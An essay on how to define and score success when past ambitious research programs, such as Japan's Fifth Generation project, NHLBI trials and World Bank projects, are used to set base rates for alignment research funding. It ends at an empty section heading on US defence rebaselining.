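# Defining and attributing success when past research programs are used as a guide to alignment research

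## What past programs can tell us, and four questions a prior may answer

Researchers and funders sometimes judge how likely an AI alignment program is to succeed by looking at earlier ambitious programs in science and engineering. They choose a group of these programs and take the share that succeeded as a first estimate. Deciding what to count as a success is harder than the counting itself. One program may change its goal halfway and meet the new one, another may fail while a rival solves the same problem, and a third may deliver exactly what it promised, a year before somebody else would have done so.

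An ambitious research program is an organised effort to reach a stated goal that is beyond current methods. *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a small, clear example. In 2003 the philanthropist Paul Allen put $100 million into a new brain science institute, whose team set out to make an atlas showing which genes are active where in the mouse brain. The team made the atlas, and later federal work, including the BRAIN Initiative, relied on it.

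A base rate is the share of past cases in a chosen group, called the reference class, in which a defined event occurred. For example, if 30 of 120 past programs met their goals, the base rate would be 25%. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before considering evidence specific to the case. Forecasters tend to conflate these terms, as Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* points out. Conflating them does some harm when the subject is research programs, because two people can accept the same base rate but hold different priors if one of them doubts that the old programs resemble the new one. They can also argue over priors when they actually counted different events.

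*From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the outside view as an approach that relies on actual performance in a class of comparable projects. The inside view starts instead from the plan at hand. In Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 procedure, which *The outside view* reproduces, a planner finds a class of similar past initiatives, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. There is no single correct class. In remarks that appear in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Daniel Kahneman said that a film director could use their own earlier films or other people's films in the same genre. He deferred on the choice to Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford, whom he called the expert, and guessed that Flyvbjerg would say to pick more than one class and think further if their statistics differ.

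Working out the distribution of outcomes for bridges or tunnels mostly means compiling recorded final costs and opening dates, but for research someone first has to decide what each outcome was.

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them, and keep doing so when the systems become more capable than the people checking their work. A funder in this field has few finished alignment programs to learn from. The proposals it receives come from people who believe in them, and the goals often concern systems that nobody has built yet. History is therefore attractive as an independent check. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, has made technical research and policy work on the risks of advanced AI one of its main areas, and it turned to the record of past technologies to inform that work.

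### A reference class in use

Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for that funder, tried to estimate when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, and had since heard only how much effort went into AI research each year and that AGI had not arrived. He then worked out what that person could reasonably believe.

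His central estimate, about 8% by 2036, is now of historical interest. He deliberately left out how AI systems work and how well they perform, and the funder's note on the current copy warns that some of the content may be out of date. The method is still instructive because it shows how a careful forecaster looks for a success rate for ambitious research.

Davidson treated each year of research as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The standard method for this is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. Applied to AI from 1956, the rule implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is implausibly high for such ambitious research. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-trial probability and used history to estimate it.

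A first-trial probability of 1/300 is easier to understand as a chance of success over a century. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then with Davidson's usual setting for how fast failures should lower the estimate, the chance of success within the first n years is n/(n + N − 1). For 1/300 and a century of effort, that is 100/399, or 25%. His preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100 gives a chance of about 9% to about 50% in the first hundred years. In the simplest version of his model, moving from the bottom of that range to the top raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%.

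Four reference classes informed the range.

| Reference class | First-trial probability that Davidson drew from it | How informative he thought it |
|---|---|---|
| "Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to build" | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technology that a serious STEM field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
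| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Only the last row of the table has good data. The research group AI Impacts had looked at how long notable conjectures take to resolve, and there is little room to argue about success there, since a conjecture has either been settled or it hasn't. Davidson reasonably doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. The class in the top row seemed far more relevant to him, but he had no success rate for it.

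He acknowledged this in his supplement on the class, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, where he wrote that ideally he would gather data on how often fields with ambitious goals succeed, but that he would instead give examples to show that they have often done very well. Chemists went from Lavoisier's treatise of 1789 to Mendeleev's periodic table by 1871. Physicists knew nothing of the electron in 1895 and had finished the standard model by 1970. The first commercial steam engine dates from 1712, and by 1860 steam engines generated 80% of power in the United States. The first solar panel was made in 1881, and by 2017 panels supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity. The examples on his full list span 78 years on average.

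Davidson's examples are fair evidence of what research can do in a century, but they don't work as a record of programs meeting their goals. Nobody in 1712 had promised 80% of American power, and no physicist in 1895 was aiming for the standard model. Davidson chose the start and end of each interval with hindsight, and the end point can be arbitrary. In the solar case it is 2.6% of world electricity, which might count as a triumph, an early stage or a disappointment, depending on what people had hoped for in 1881. The atomic bomb is a better example because a project did set out to build it, but the supplement's interval starts in 1930, years before the project did.

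The list also contains no failures, so we can't use it to calculate a success rate. Davidson said that he had chosen the examples because they turned out to be successes, and he cut his conservative estimate by a factor of 3 to allow for this. He thought the bias was limited for two reasons. He defined a trial as a year of sustained effort by a serious field, and a hopeless field would probably not keep going for many years. Most experts also thought AGI was feasible. The argument about sustained effort seems weak, since alchemists kept going for centuries. The factor of 3 may be about right or far too small, and we would need a count of failed programs to find out.

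A reader of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method on the forum LessWrong, objected more harshly that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. This is less damaging than it sounds, because one can set the chance of success over twenty or a hundred years and derive the yearly figure from it, as Davidson suggested. But the probabilities are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability. His figure was 1/300, or about 0.3%, from which he derived a 4% probability of AGI by 2036.

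Davidson defined success well enough for AGI itself. His definition specifies a capability, a standard and a price, and it applies regardless of who builds the system. He had no comparable definition for the past cases, and he suggested that future research collect goals as central to their fields as AGI is to AI research and find out how often the fields achieved them. Anyone who takes up that suggestion needs to decide what they want the answer for before they start collecting cases.

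### Choosing the question

A record of past programs can help with at least four questions about a new one:

1. Will the program meet its stated goal?
2. Will anyone solve the problem in time?
3. How much does this program raise the chance that someone solves it in time?
4. What do people gain if the program misses its goal?

Different people need answers to different questions. A director who has promised a result to a board wants to know whether the program will meet its stated goal. A government deciding whether it can count on a solution by a certain date should not care who finds it. A funder choosing between proposals wants to know what difference the money makes, and a cautious funder will also ask what would remain if the main approach fails. Davidson's forecast addressed question 2, because it concerned whether anyone would build AGI by a given year.

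An example with invented numbers shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose 100 research problems each have one ambitious program working on them, and 40 of the problems are solved by the deadline. In 25 of those 40 cases, the program solved the problem by meeting its full stated goal. In the other 15, either an outside group solved the problem, or the program fell short and others finished the work. Among 100 comparable problems for which nobody set up a program, researchers solved 30 by the same deadline.

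**Whether the program meets its goal.** The answer is 25%. To reach it, a scorer needs the goal as it stood when the funder approved the program, including the standard and the date, and a rule for goal drift, meaning any later change to these. Otherwise a program can raise its score by lowering its target. The scorer makes no other adjustments, so a program that met its goal still counts if a competitor did the same thing a week earlier, and one that got most of the way doesn't count.

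The example assumes that meeting the goal solves the problem, which can easily be false in alignment research. A team might promise a method for detecting one kind of deception in one kind of model, deliver it on time, and leave the larger problem open. If many programs set such modest goals, the share of programs that meet their goals could be well above the share of problems solved.

The prior probability that **anyone solves the problem in time** is 40%. The scorer needs a deadline and a definition of the solved problem that does not depend on any one program's plan. Every solution before the deadline counts, whoever produced it, including solutions to the 15 problems that outsiders or joint efforts solved.

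For this question, solutions that would have arrived without the program still count, because the problems are solved either way. Researchers solved 30 of the problems that had no program, and subtracting those from the 40 solved with one would leave a success rate of only 10%. Someone who planned on that rate would expect 90 of the 100 problems to stay open, when only 60 do. In alignment, this mistake would make the future look more dangerous than the record implies.

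**How much the program raises the chance.** The rate is 40% with programs and 30% without them, so the answer is the difference, 10 percentage points. A funder who credits the programs with all 40 points overstates their effect by a factor of four. An estimate based on the 25 programs that met their goals is still too high, because someone else would have solved some of those problems.

The 10-point difference depends heavily on what counts as "comparable". If founders start programs where a breakthrough already looks close, many of their problems would have been solved anyway, and the programs' true effect is smaller. If founders choose problems that everyone else has given up on, the effect is larger. It is hard to estimate what would have happened without a program. Allen's institute plainly met its goal of producing a mouse brain atlas, but it was founded on the idea that a coordinated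 team could succeed where a series of ordinary grants would not. We can't tell from the finished atlas whether ordinary grants would have produced one a few years later. The 10 points are also a net figure. Programs might have led to 14 solutions and prevented 4, for instance by hiring people away from a better approach.

A funder could put this question to reviewers directly. Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, set out a method for doing so, and the Federation of American Scientists was piloting a simpler version of it with the forecasting platform Metaculus. In the full method, for each possible outcome of a proposal, reviewers estimate the chance that it occurs if the funder pays, the chance that it occurs if the funder does not, its scientific impact and its social impact. Multiplying the chances by the values and adding up gives a total expected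 utility (TEU), and the funder's contribution is then

"but for" impact = TEU(funding) − TEU(no funding).

If every solved problem is worth one unit, the invented example correctly gives 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. Both sides of the subtraction have to include everyone who might solve the problem. Wu and Dworkin split the chance of success with funding into two factors, the chance that the outcome is possible in nature and the chance that the proposed method achieves it. This leaves out cases where the funded team fails and somebody else succeeds. In the example, omitting those cases cuts the funded side from 40% to roughly 25% while the unfunded side stays at 30%, so the programs appear to have lowered the chance of a solution by 5 points. Read literally, their reviewer question avoids this error, because it is about whether the outcome will occur if the proposal gets funding, whoever achieves it.

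The pilot did not run into this problem because Wu and Dworkin assumed that the chance of success without funding was about zero and did not ask reviewers to estimate it. Their reason was that the proposals came from focused research organizations, a type of non-profit meant for problems that neither universities nor companies have much reason to pursue. The assumption may well hold for such proposals, but they warned that it does not generalise. It would be a poor default for alignment research wherever several groups are working on the same problem.

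They also noted that such forecasts can't be fully checked. The funder either pays for a proposal or doesn't, so only one of its two probability forecasts can ever be compared with what happened. A group of similar problems without programs is an imperfect substitute for the missing observation.

**What people gain if the goal is missed.** The hundred problems show that 75 programs missed their goals and that 60 problems stayed open, but not what those programs left behind. To answer this question, the scorer needs a list of other outcomes and a way to value them. Wu and Dworkin's secondary outcomes are methods, tools or datasets made along the way, unplanned discoveries, and new aims that the team adopted as it learned more. A null result can also have value, since other researchers learn from it that an approach fails, but Wu and Dworkin left null results out of the pilot to spare reviewers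 extra work.

Valuing these gains takes judgment. In the pilot, reviewers scored impact from 1 to 10, with each point representing a doubling, because a few scientific projects matter far more than the rest. On this scale, a failed program with one widely used by-product can be worth more than several that met minor goals. The comparison with no program applies here too, so if another group would have written the same software a month later, the program gets credit for only a month. Anyone adding these gains to the value of the main goal should multiply them by the chance of missing that goal, which is 75% in the example. Otherwise, the total would include them even when the program succeeds.

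### Would one success rate be enough?

One might object that separating these questions helps little. There are few past programs, people will dispute every definition, and each extra question gives the scorer another chance to reach the answer they hoped for. On this view, it may be better to agree on one rough success rate and accept its faults.

The first three questions have the same answer when a program is the only serious effort on its problem, its goal is exactly to solve that problem, and nobody else would have solved it. The pilot by Wu and Dworkin was designed around roughly that situation, and one number for the chance of success was good enough there.

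The objection is also right that the difference a program makes is hard to measure. Suppose the two groups of 100 problems were random samples from much larger populations. The usual 95% margin of error on the 40% rate would be about 10 points. The margin on the 10-point difference would be about 13 points, so even this record would be compatible with programs that made no difference. Real records of ambitious programs will often be smaller and messier.

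But a funder who uses a single rate still makes the comparison, only without examining it. Take a second invented field, in which researchers solve 20 of 100 problems that have a program and 2 of 100 that do not. Its success rate with a program is half that of the earlier field (20% against 40%), but programs make nearly twice as much difference (18 points against 10). A funder with only one success rate for each field would send the money to the wrong field, and better data on that rate would only make the funder more confident in the mistake.

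The worry about motivated scoring is a reason to keep the questions separate. If a report says only that "40% of these programs succeeded", readers can't tell whether the programs met their goals or whether anyone solved the problem. A scorer who records the 25%, 40% and 30% figures separately has much less room to choose the flattering one afterwards. Readers who care about a different question can also work out their own answer.

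## Finding the original goal and an independent judge

In the invented example, 25 of the 100 programs met their full stated goal, and the scorer knew what those goals were. Finding the goals of real programs takes some research, because the people who run a program describe its aims many times over the years, to audiences who want to hear different things. The scorer is looking for the original goal, which is the one the program had when the funder approved it.

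### Choosing between documents

A team states its aims in a funding request and often again, more grandly, in a launch speech. A legislature that funds the work may set out what it expects in a founding law. A contract or grant agreement lists what the team owes. These texts can easily conflict, since a team has good reason to promise a lot when asking for money and as little as possible in a contract that somebody might enforce.

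A workable rule is to take the original goal from the last text the funder approved before releasing the money. Both sides had accepted it by then, and neither knew how the work would turn out. This text is usually the contract, or the law together with the request behind it. The launch speech matters only when no approved text survives or when the approved text refers to it. If two texts of equal standing conflict, the scorer should judge the program against both and publish both verdicts.

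This rule favours programs whose documents state cautious goals, which a program can meet without achieving much. BetterEvaluation's *Outcome classification* describes how World Bank evaluators sorted the stated objectives of 989 projects into four levels. Level 1 covers deliverables such as a transport plan, level 2 covers direct improvements such as better access to a service, and levels 3 and 4 cover wider gains in people's lives. Of the ordinary investment projects, 72% aimed at level 2 and only 1% at level 4. The evaluators suspected that staff had learned to state objectives they could achieve and measure before the project closed, because the Bank rates projects on their stated objectives. But they found no significant link between the level of an objective and the project's later rating.

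A scorer can copy this idea and note the level of each goal, so that readers can see whether a high success rate comes from modest promises. The rest of the record needs four entries, in the program's own words where possible:

- the result that the team promised
- the standard, meaning how good the result had to be and how anyone would measure it
- the deadline
- the date of commitment.

The last entry determines which later statements count as goal drift. If the team never set a standard, the scorer should leave that entry blank, because the record is meant to prevent scorers from choosing a standard after seeing the outcome.

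### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project shows how much the choice of document matters. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched it in 1982 to build a new kind of computer around logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws inferences from them. Many processors would work on those inferences in parallel. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They worked at a new institute called ICOT.

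Several texts could serve as the source of the Fifth Generation project's original goal. JIPDEC (1982), the journal of a Japanese computing body, carried a summary of a preliminary study from 1979 and 1980. According to JIPDEC, Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo chaired the main planning committee. He also gave the keynote at the project's international conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The keynote appears in the proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, with the subtitle "Preliminary Report on Fifth Generation Computer Systems", so it was also a planning report. The government set up the project the following year, which makes the 1981 report the natural place to look for the original goal.

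The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel reviewed the project in June 1992. His *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) described four standards for judging it, which led him to different verdicts. An accountant would check the results against the targets in the 1981 report, and Bibel felt that the project had reached all the core ones and dropped some minor topics for good reasons. A journalist would compare the results with public expectations, which had been far too high. An economist would look for economic impact, find almost none, and call the project a total failure so far. Bibel preferred to compare the world with the project to the world without it, and on that basis he called it an outstanding success.

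Ehud Shapiro (1992), another logic programming researcher, was asked to assess the project in the same month. He gave two more standards for judging it, and another appears in press coverage.

| Source of the goal | What would count as success | Verdict in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Core targets in the 1981 report | Reaching the planned technical milestones | Met, in Bibel's opinion |
| The performance target | 100 million logical inferences per second in the project's own language, KL1 | Met, according to Bibel |
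| The aims as Shapiro recorded them in 1982 | Integrated hardware and software suited to the major applications of the next decade, and more prestige for Japan | "Fully achieved", according to Shapiro |
| The hopes of the project's supporters | Proof beyond doubt that logic programming is superior, with commercial uses well on their way | Missed, according to Shapiro |
| Press accounts | Japan takes the lead in computer technology | Missed |

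The press verdict comes from a New York Times story reproduced on a San José State University page. The story is datelined 4 June, the date on Bibel's report. The caption quotes Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, on the criticism he was facing because "we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

The 1981 report doesn't fully settle what the original goal was, because it seems to have contained two. Bibel wrote that the planners had included a vision of knowledge engineering (building systems that reason with expert knowledge) for political reasons, and that the public then mistook this vision for the final target. If a scorer counted only the passages with a measurable standard or a date, the project would look like a success. But if the planners included the vision to win support, some supporters may have funded the project because of it. Ignoring the vision would let a program raise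 money by promising a grand goal and then be judged only on a smaller one. The fairest record gives separate verdicts on the measurable targets and the vision.

Later statements can't settle what the planners meant. In 1987 Fuchi, in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, said that the project proposed "basic technologies" for future advanced systems, including machine translation. Basic technologies are much easier to deliver than a working translation system. The planners may well have intended this from the start, but a scorer would have to show it from the 1981 text. Even the performance target needs a date, and Bibel didn't say when the project adopted it.

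Memory is no better a guide. When Shapiro arrived in Tokyo, somebody showed him the report he had written on the project ten years earlier. He remembered none of its contents, and he changed his presentation after reading it.

He judged ICOT favourably because he thought it had built a system suited to the major applications of the decade, although he accepted that its applications had proved only that the approach was practical. The software ran only on ICOT's own machines, which the workshop speakers agreed had reduced its impact. Because there was no standard for success, a stricter judge could have concluded from the same facts and the same sentence from 1982 that ICOT had missed the goal.

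Neither man was a neutral judge. Bibel had shared Fuchi's vision since they met in 1979, had given an invited lecture at the 1981 conference, and said that readers might regard his judgment as biased. Shapiro likened the evaluation workshop to "psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, as members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and urge the officials to extend ICOT's life. Shapiro added that such uniform opinions might be sensible.

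Still, a scorer can use partisan testimony. Some speakers said that investing so much in hardware had been a mistake, and Shapiro conceded that the hoped-for superiority had not appeared. These admissions deserve more weight than the speakers' praise because they went against the speakers' own interests. The scorer should mark the claim that the project reached its core targets as coming from a friend of the project until somebody else checks it. Rivals and reporters have biases too, so a good judge is someone who did not help set the goals and gains nothing from either verdict.

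Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026), in *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, point out that funders everywhere have experts review proposals, but independent reviewers seldom reassess individual projects afterwards. For many past programs, a scorer will therefore find only the program's own account of how it went.

### How much flexible goals and friendly judges add

Medical trials can show what happens when researchers can no longer choose their goal after seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, searched for every large trial between 1970 and 2012 that was funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested a drug or dietary supplement against cardiovascular disease, and cost more than $500,000 a year. They found 55. They recalculated the results to a common statistical standard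 and checked whether each treatment had significantly improved the trial's primary outcome, the main measure by which investigators judge a treatment.

Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing. Registration required them to declare their primary outcome in advance.

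Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Including the two that succeeded on their primary outcome, between 12 and 14 of the later trials (48% to 56%) found a significant benefit on at least one measure, which is close to the 57% of the earlier period. We would expect this if the treatments had stayed about as good as before and investigators had lost the freedom to pick their best result. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a primary outcome.

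Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations:

- Later trials might have compared new treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos, but the share that used placebos hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after).
- Industry had a hand in 23 of the 25 later trials, but this should have produced more positive results.
- Good new drugs might have become scarcer. Kaplan and Irvin doubted this, since nearly all the treatments had already done well enough in earlier studies to win approval.
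- Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for any extra treatment to show a benefit. They accepted that this might explain part of the fall.
- The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

Registration began for all of these trials at about the same time, so nobody can separate its effect from that of other changes around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin made no causal claim. Five of the 24 earlier trials that reported deaths from all causes found a significant reduction, against at most one of the later trials. That difference could be chance, but if it is real, something besides the choice of outcome must have changed, because investigators have little room to reinterpret a death. The 8% also looks unusually low compared with the results in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*,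 where 33 of 120 very large trials (about 28%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The full gap of 49 percentage points is therefore probably too high an estimate of what flexible goals add.

Psychologists have a similar comparison. For a registered report, a journal reviews the research plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. It considered only the first hypothesis in each, which the results supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

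In ordinary papers, researchers can adjust a hypothesis or an analysis until it succeeds, and studies that fail may never appear in a journal. Scheel and colleagues thought that registered reports plausibly reduce one or both of these biases. Some of the gap between the two formats may not reflect bias, since researchers might choose registered reports for claims they already doubt. For the history of research programs, missing failures are as worrying as adjusted analyses, because programs that fail early and quietly may leave no record for a scorer to find.

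Both of these comparisons concern fixing the goal in advance. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 illustrate the added effect of judging one's own success. He made them in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book from the late 1990s. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of them and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. From these grades he claimed a success rate of 86%.

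Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had nine volunteers grade 172 predictions from the same book on a scale from true to false. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second, separately recruited group judged 30% true and 57% false. Kurzweil's own figure was therefore two to three times as high as the volunteers'.

Kurzweil's explanations of his assessments rely on readings that are each arguable but all favour him. He had predicted that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because they carried phones in shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. He had predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counted cameras and music players as computers. When a technology was a few years late, he could call the prediction essentially correct because the book had dated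 its predictions by decade.

The results aren't fully comparable, because Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text differently. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so the forecast got half marks even though the interesting part was wrong. Another reader suggested that the volunteers might not have known how widespread some new technologies had become.

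Independent graders can also disagree widely. The blogger Dan Luu checked a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, taken from Wikipedia, and found 7% of them accurate. An outside judge removes the self-interest but can still be strict or lenient, so the scorer also needs a written standard.

### What carries over to research programs

The direction of these results very probably carries over to research programs. The leaders of a research program have even more outcomes to choose from than the investigators in a heart trial. After ten years, they can present software, papers, trained staff or foreign imitators as what they wanted all along. They also state their goals loosely, as Kurzweil did, and often judge their own success.

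The 8% and 44% figures are poor base rates for ambitious research, because they measure how often a treatment beat the alternative, not how often a program delivered what it promised. A well-run trial that finds no benefit has still answered its question, and the answer can be worth far more than the trial cost. One of the Women's Health Initiative hormone trials found that oestrogen with progestin caused harm, and Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis that estimated a return of about $140 for every dollar spent on the trial.

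Kurzweil could do little to make most of his predictions come true, whereas program leaders can work towards their goal and, while the work is under way, steer it towards the easiest reading of that goal. A program also usually has one main goal, so a single generous reading can turn a failure into a success. In a list of 147 predictions, a single generous reading changes the overall score by less than one percentage point.

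A success rate built from programs' own reports is probably too high. The calculation of the prior should determine how far to correct it. A scorer can avoid much of the problem by starting from the original documents.

### A coding procedure

Two coders can do the scoring, and a third person can prepare the files. None of the three should have a stake in the programs or their rivals.

1. The third person collects the documents for each program and hands over only those written up to the date of commitment. Later prefaces and anniversary histories stay out.
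2. Each coder works alone and copies out the result, standard, deadline and date of commitment, and notes the level of the goal. The coder also describes one observation that would show that the program had met the goal and one that would show that it had missed it.
3. Both coders date and lock these records before either of them reads about outcomes.
4. Each coder then reads the evidence on outcomes and marks the goal as met or missed. If the only evidence comes from the program or its friends, the coder says so.
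5. The coders publish their separate verdicts before they discuss any differences.

The procedure can't make coders forget what they already know. Many people have heard that the Fifth Generation project disappointed, and this could affect how they read a sentence from 1981. Coders from outside the field will know less, and all coders can write down beforehand what they believe happened to each program.

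The amount of disagreement matters more than it may seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two coders judge 50 programs and each marks 15 of them as successes. They agree on 40 programs, of which both call 10 successes and 30 failures. Agreement of 80% sounds good, but two coders who each handed out 15 successes at random would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

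kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

The coders' agreement exceeds chance by about half of the maximum possible margin. Each coder found a success rate of 30%, but the rate is 20% if both must agree on a success and 40% if one is enough. Reporting only the 30% would hide that range.

Some goals will be too vague to score. In Armstrong's exercise, the volunteers could not decide on slightly more than 10% of the predictions, while Kurzweil's four grades did not include one for undecidable predictions. When Armstrong later asked for volunteers to grade the predictions for 2019, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, one participant could not work out what a sentence about employees' learning predicted. A simple rule is to call a goal unscorable if either coder can't describe an observation that would show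 failure, or if the two coders describe tests that could give opposite results on the same facts.

Dropping unscorable programs without comment would hide how much the result depends on them. In another invented set of 40 programs, 12 met their goals, 20 missed them and 8 had goals too vague to score. The success rate is 38% among the 32 scorable programs, 30% if all the vague ones count as missed, and 50% if they all count as met. The scorer should publish all three. A funder with a clearly worded proposal can reasonably start from the 38%, since it comes from programs that also had clear goals. If the proposal is too vague to score, the funder should ask for a clearer one before using any of these rates.

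## Scoring a program whose goals changed

By the time a long program ends, its team may have spent years working towards something other than the goal in its founding documents. An invented program shows the forms that goal drift can take. In 2020 a team promises a malaria vaccine that will prevent 80% of infections, in adults and children, by 2030. Later the team could:

- lower the standard to 50% of infections
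- narrow the scope to children under five
- move the date to 2035
- substitute another goal, such as a faster blood test for malaria
- revise the goal because of something it has learned.

For instance, early trials might show that the parasite quickly escapes the immunity that the vaccine produces. The team might then switch to a vaccine that stops infected people from passing the parasite on to mosquitoes. The reason for a revision like this distinguishes it from other changes, so it may also lower the standard or delay the date. A team in trouble has a strong incentive to present any other change as a lesson learned, so a scorer can't rely on the team's own explanation.

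The World Bank and the US Department of Defense have had to judge many projects whose goals changed. The Bank grades a project against its old goals and its new ones, then averages the grades. US defense law compares a program's cost with both its original plan and its latest one, and requires a report to Congress if the cost exceeds either by a large enough margin.

### The World Bank's split rating

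When a project financed by the World Bank closes, the staff who ran it rate the outcome, and the Bank's own evaluation office checks their ratings. The rules for projects with revised objectives are in the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Guidance Manual for Independent Evaluation Group Validators* (2024). They are meant to hold a project to the outcome it promised without penalising reasonable adaptations along the way. The procedure has four steps:

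1. The evaluators find the date on which the Bank formally approved the new objectives, and work out how much money it paid out before and after that date.
2. They rate how far the project achieved each set of objectives. Each rating covers the project's whole life, including the years when the other set applied.
3. They combine each achievement rating with single ratings for the project's relevance and efficiency. This gives one outcome grade for each set of objectives, from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory). The lowest grade on the satisfactory side is 4.
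4. They weight each grade by the share of the money paid out while those objectives were in force, add up the results, and round to the nearest whole number.

The manual's worked example comes from a project in Rwanda that aimed to improve access to vocational training, the quality of the training, and how well it met demand. The Bank revised the objectives twice.

| | Original objectives | After first revision | After second revision |
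|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Modest | Substantial | High |
| Outcome grade | 3 (moderately unsatisfactory) | 4 (moderately satisfactory) | 4 (moderately satisfactory) |
| Money paid out | $2.9 million | $20.5 million | $5.8 million |
| Share of money | 9.9% | 70.2% | 19.9% |
| Grade × share | 0.30 | 2.81 | 0.79 |

The weighted grades add up to 3.9, which rounds to 4. The project therefore failed on its three original goals, with only modest achievement on each, but passed overall.

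A project can fail on its original goals and still pass overall. If it earns a 3 on its original goals and a 4 on its revised ones, its average is 4 minus the share of money spent under the original goals, which rounds up to a pass whenever that share is below one half. With grades of 3 and 5, the project passes if the share is below three quarters, and with grades of 2 and 4, it passes if the share is below one quarter.

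*Illustrative Examples for Independent Evaluation Group Validators* (World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, 2024) describes a Liberian health project that got a 3 on its original objectives and a 5 overall. In 2017 the Bank dropped two objectives on which the project did poorly, infectious disease services and the response to Ebola, and added primary care. In 2019 it cut the targets for auditing deaths from 80% to 65% for mothers and 45% for newborns. The paper approving these cuts described the new targets as realistic estimates based on progress to date. The project earned a 6 against the new targets, and 57.5% of the money was disbursed after the 2019 cuts.

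The 2019 cut looks like the abuse that the split rating is supposed to prevent, but it mattered less than the 2017 revision and didn't change the final grade. If the evaluators had applied the 2017 goals to all the later spending, the average would have been about 4.6 instead of 5.1, and both round to 5.

Evaluators normally split a project's rating if the project became less ambitious, even when its budget shrank in proportion. If it became more ambitious, they usually judge it on the higher goals alone, though they may split the rating if it met the old targets and missed the added ones. They don't split the rating when a new indicator measures the same aim better, as when an education project in Laos switched from counting children to reporting percentages. If a project's staff claim that a changed goal is as demanding as the old one, they have to justify the claim.

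Evaluators also ignored two extensions of the Liberian project's closing date. A lender may reasonably care more about whether clinics improved than when, but research programs often have deadlines that matter.

### The trouble with weighting by money

The Bank weights by spending partly to reward teams that recognise problems early. It also wants to discourage what its evaluators call the late "lowering of the bar", when a team cuts its targets to match what it has already achieved. These aims make sense for a lender that supervises its projects, but much less sense for estimating a base rate for research.

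Suppose a hypothetical program earns a 2 on its original goal and a 4 on an easier one that replaced it. If it switched goals after spending 10% of its money, its spending-weighted average is 3.8 and it passes. If it switched after spending 60%, its average is 2.8 and it fails, even though it delivered the same thing. If it switched after approval but before the first payment, the original goal would have no weight.

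Research programs may be especially prone to this, because planning and hiring usually cost less than the equipment and trials that come later. A program could abandon its founding goal three years into a ten-year plan, having spent only a small part of its budget, even though the funder approved the whole budget with that goal in mind. The amount spent before the program dropped its goal hardly matters to someone deciding whether to believe a new proposal.

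Averaging also hides how the program did on each set of goals. An average of 4 could come from a program that did moderately well on both sets or from one that got a 2 on the original goals and a 6 on the replacements. The separate grades are more useful than the average, and the Bank's method already produces them.

### Rebaselining in US defence programs

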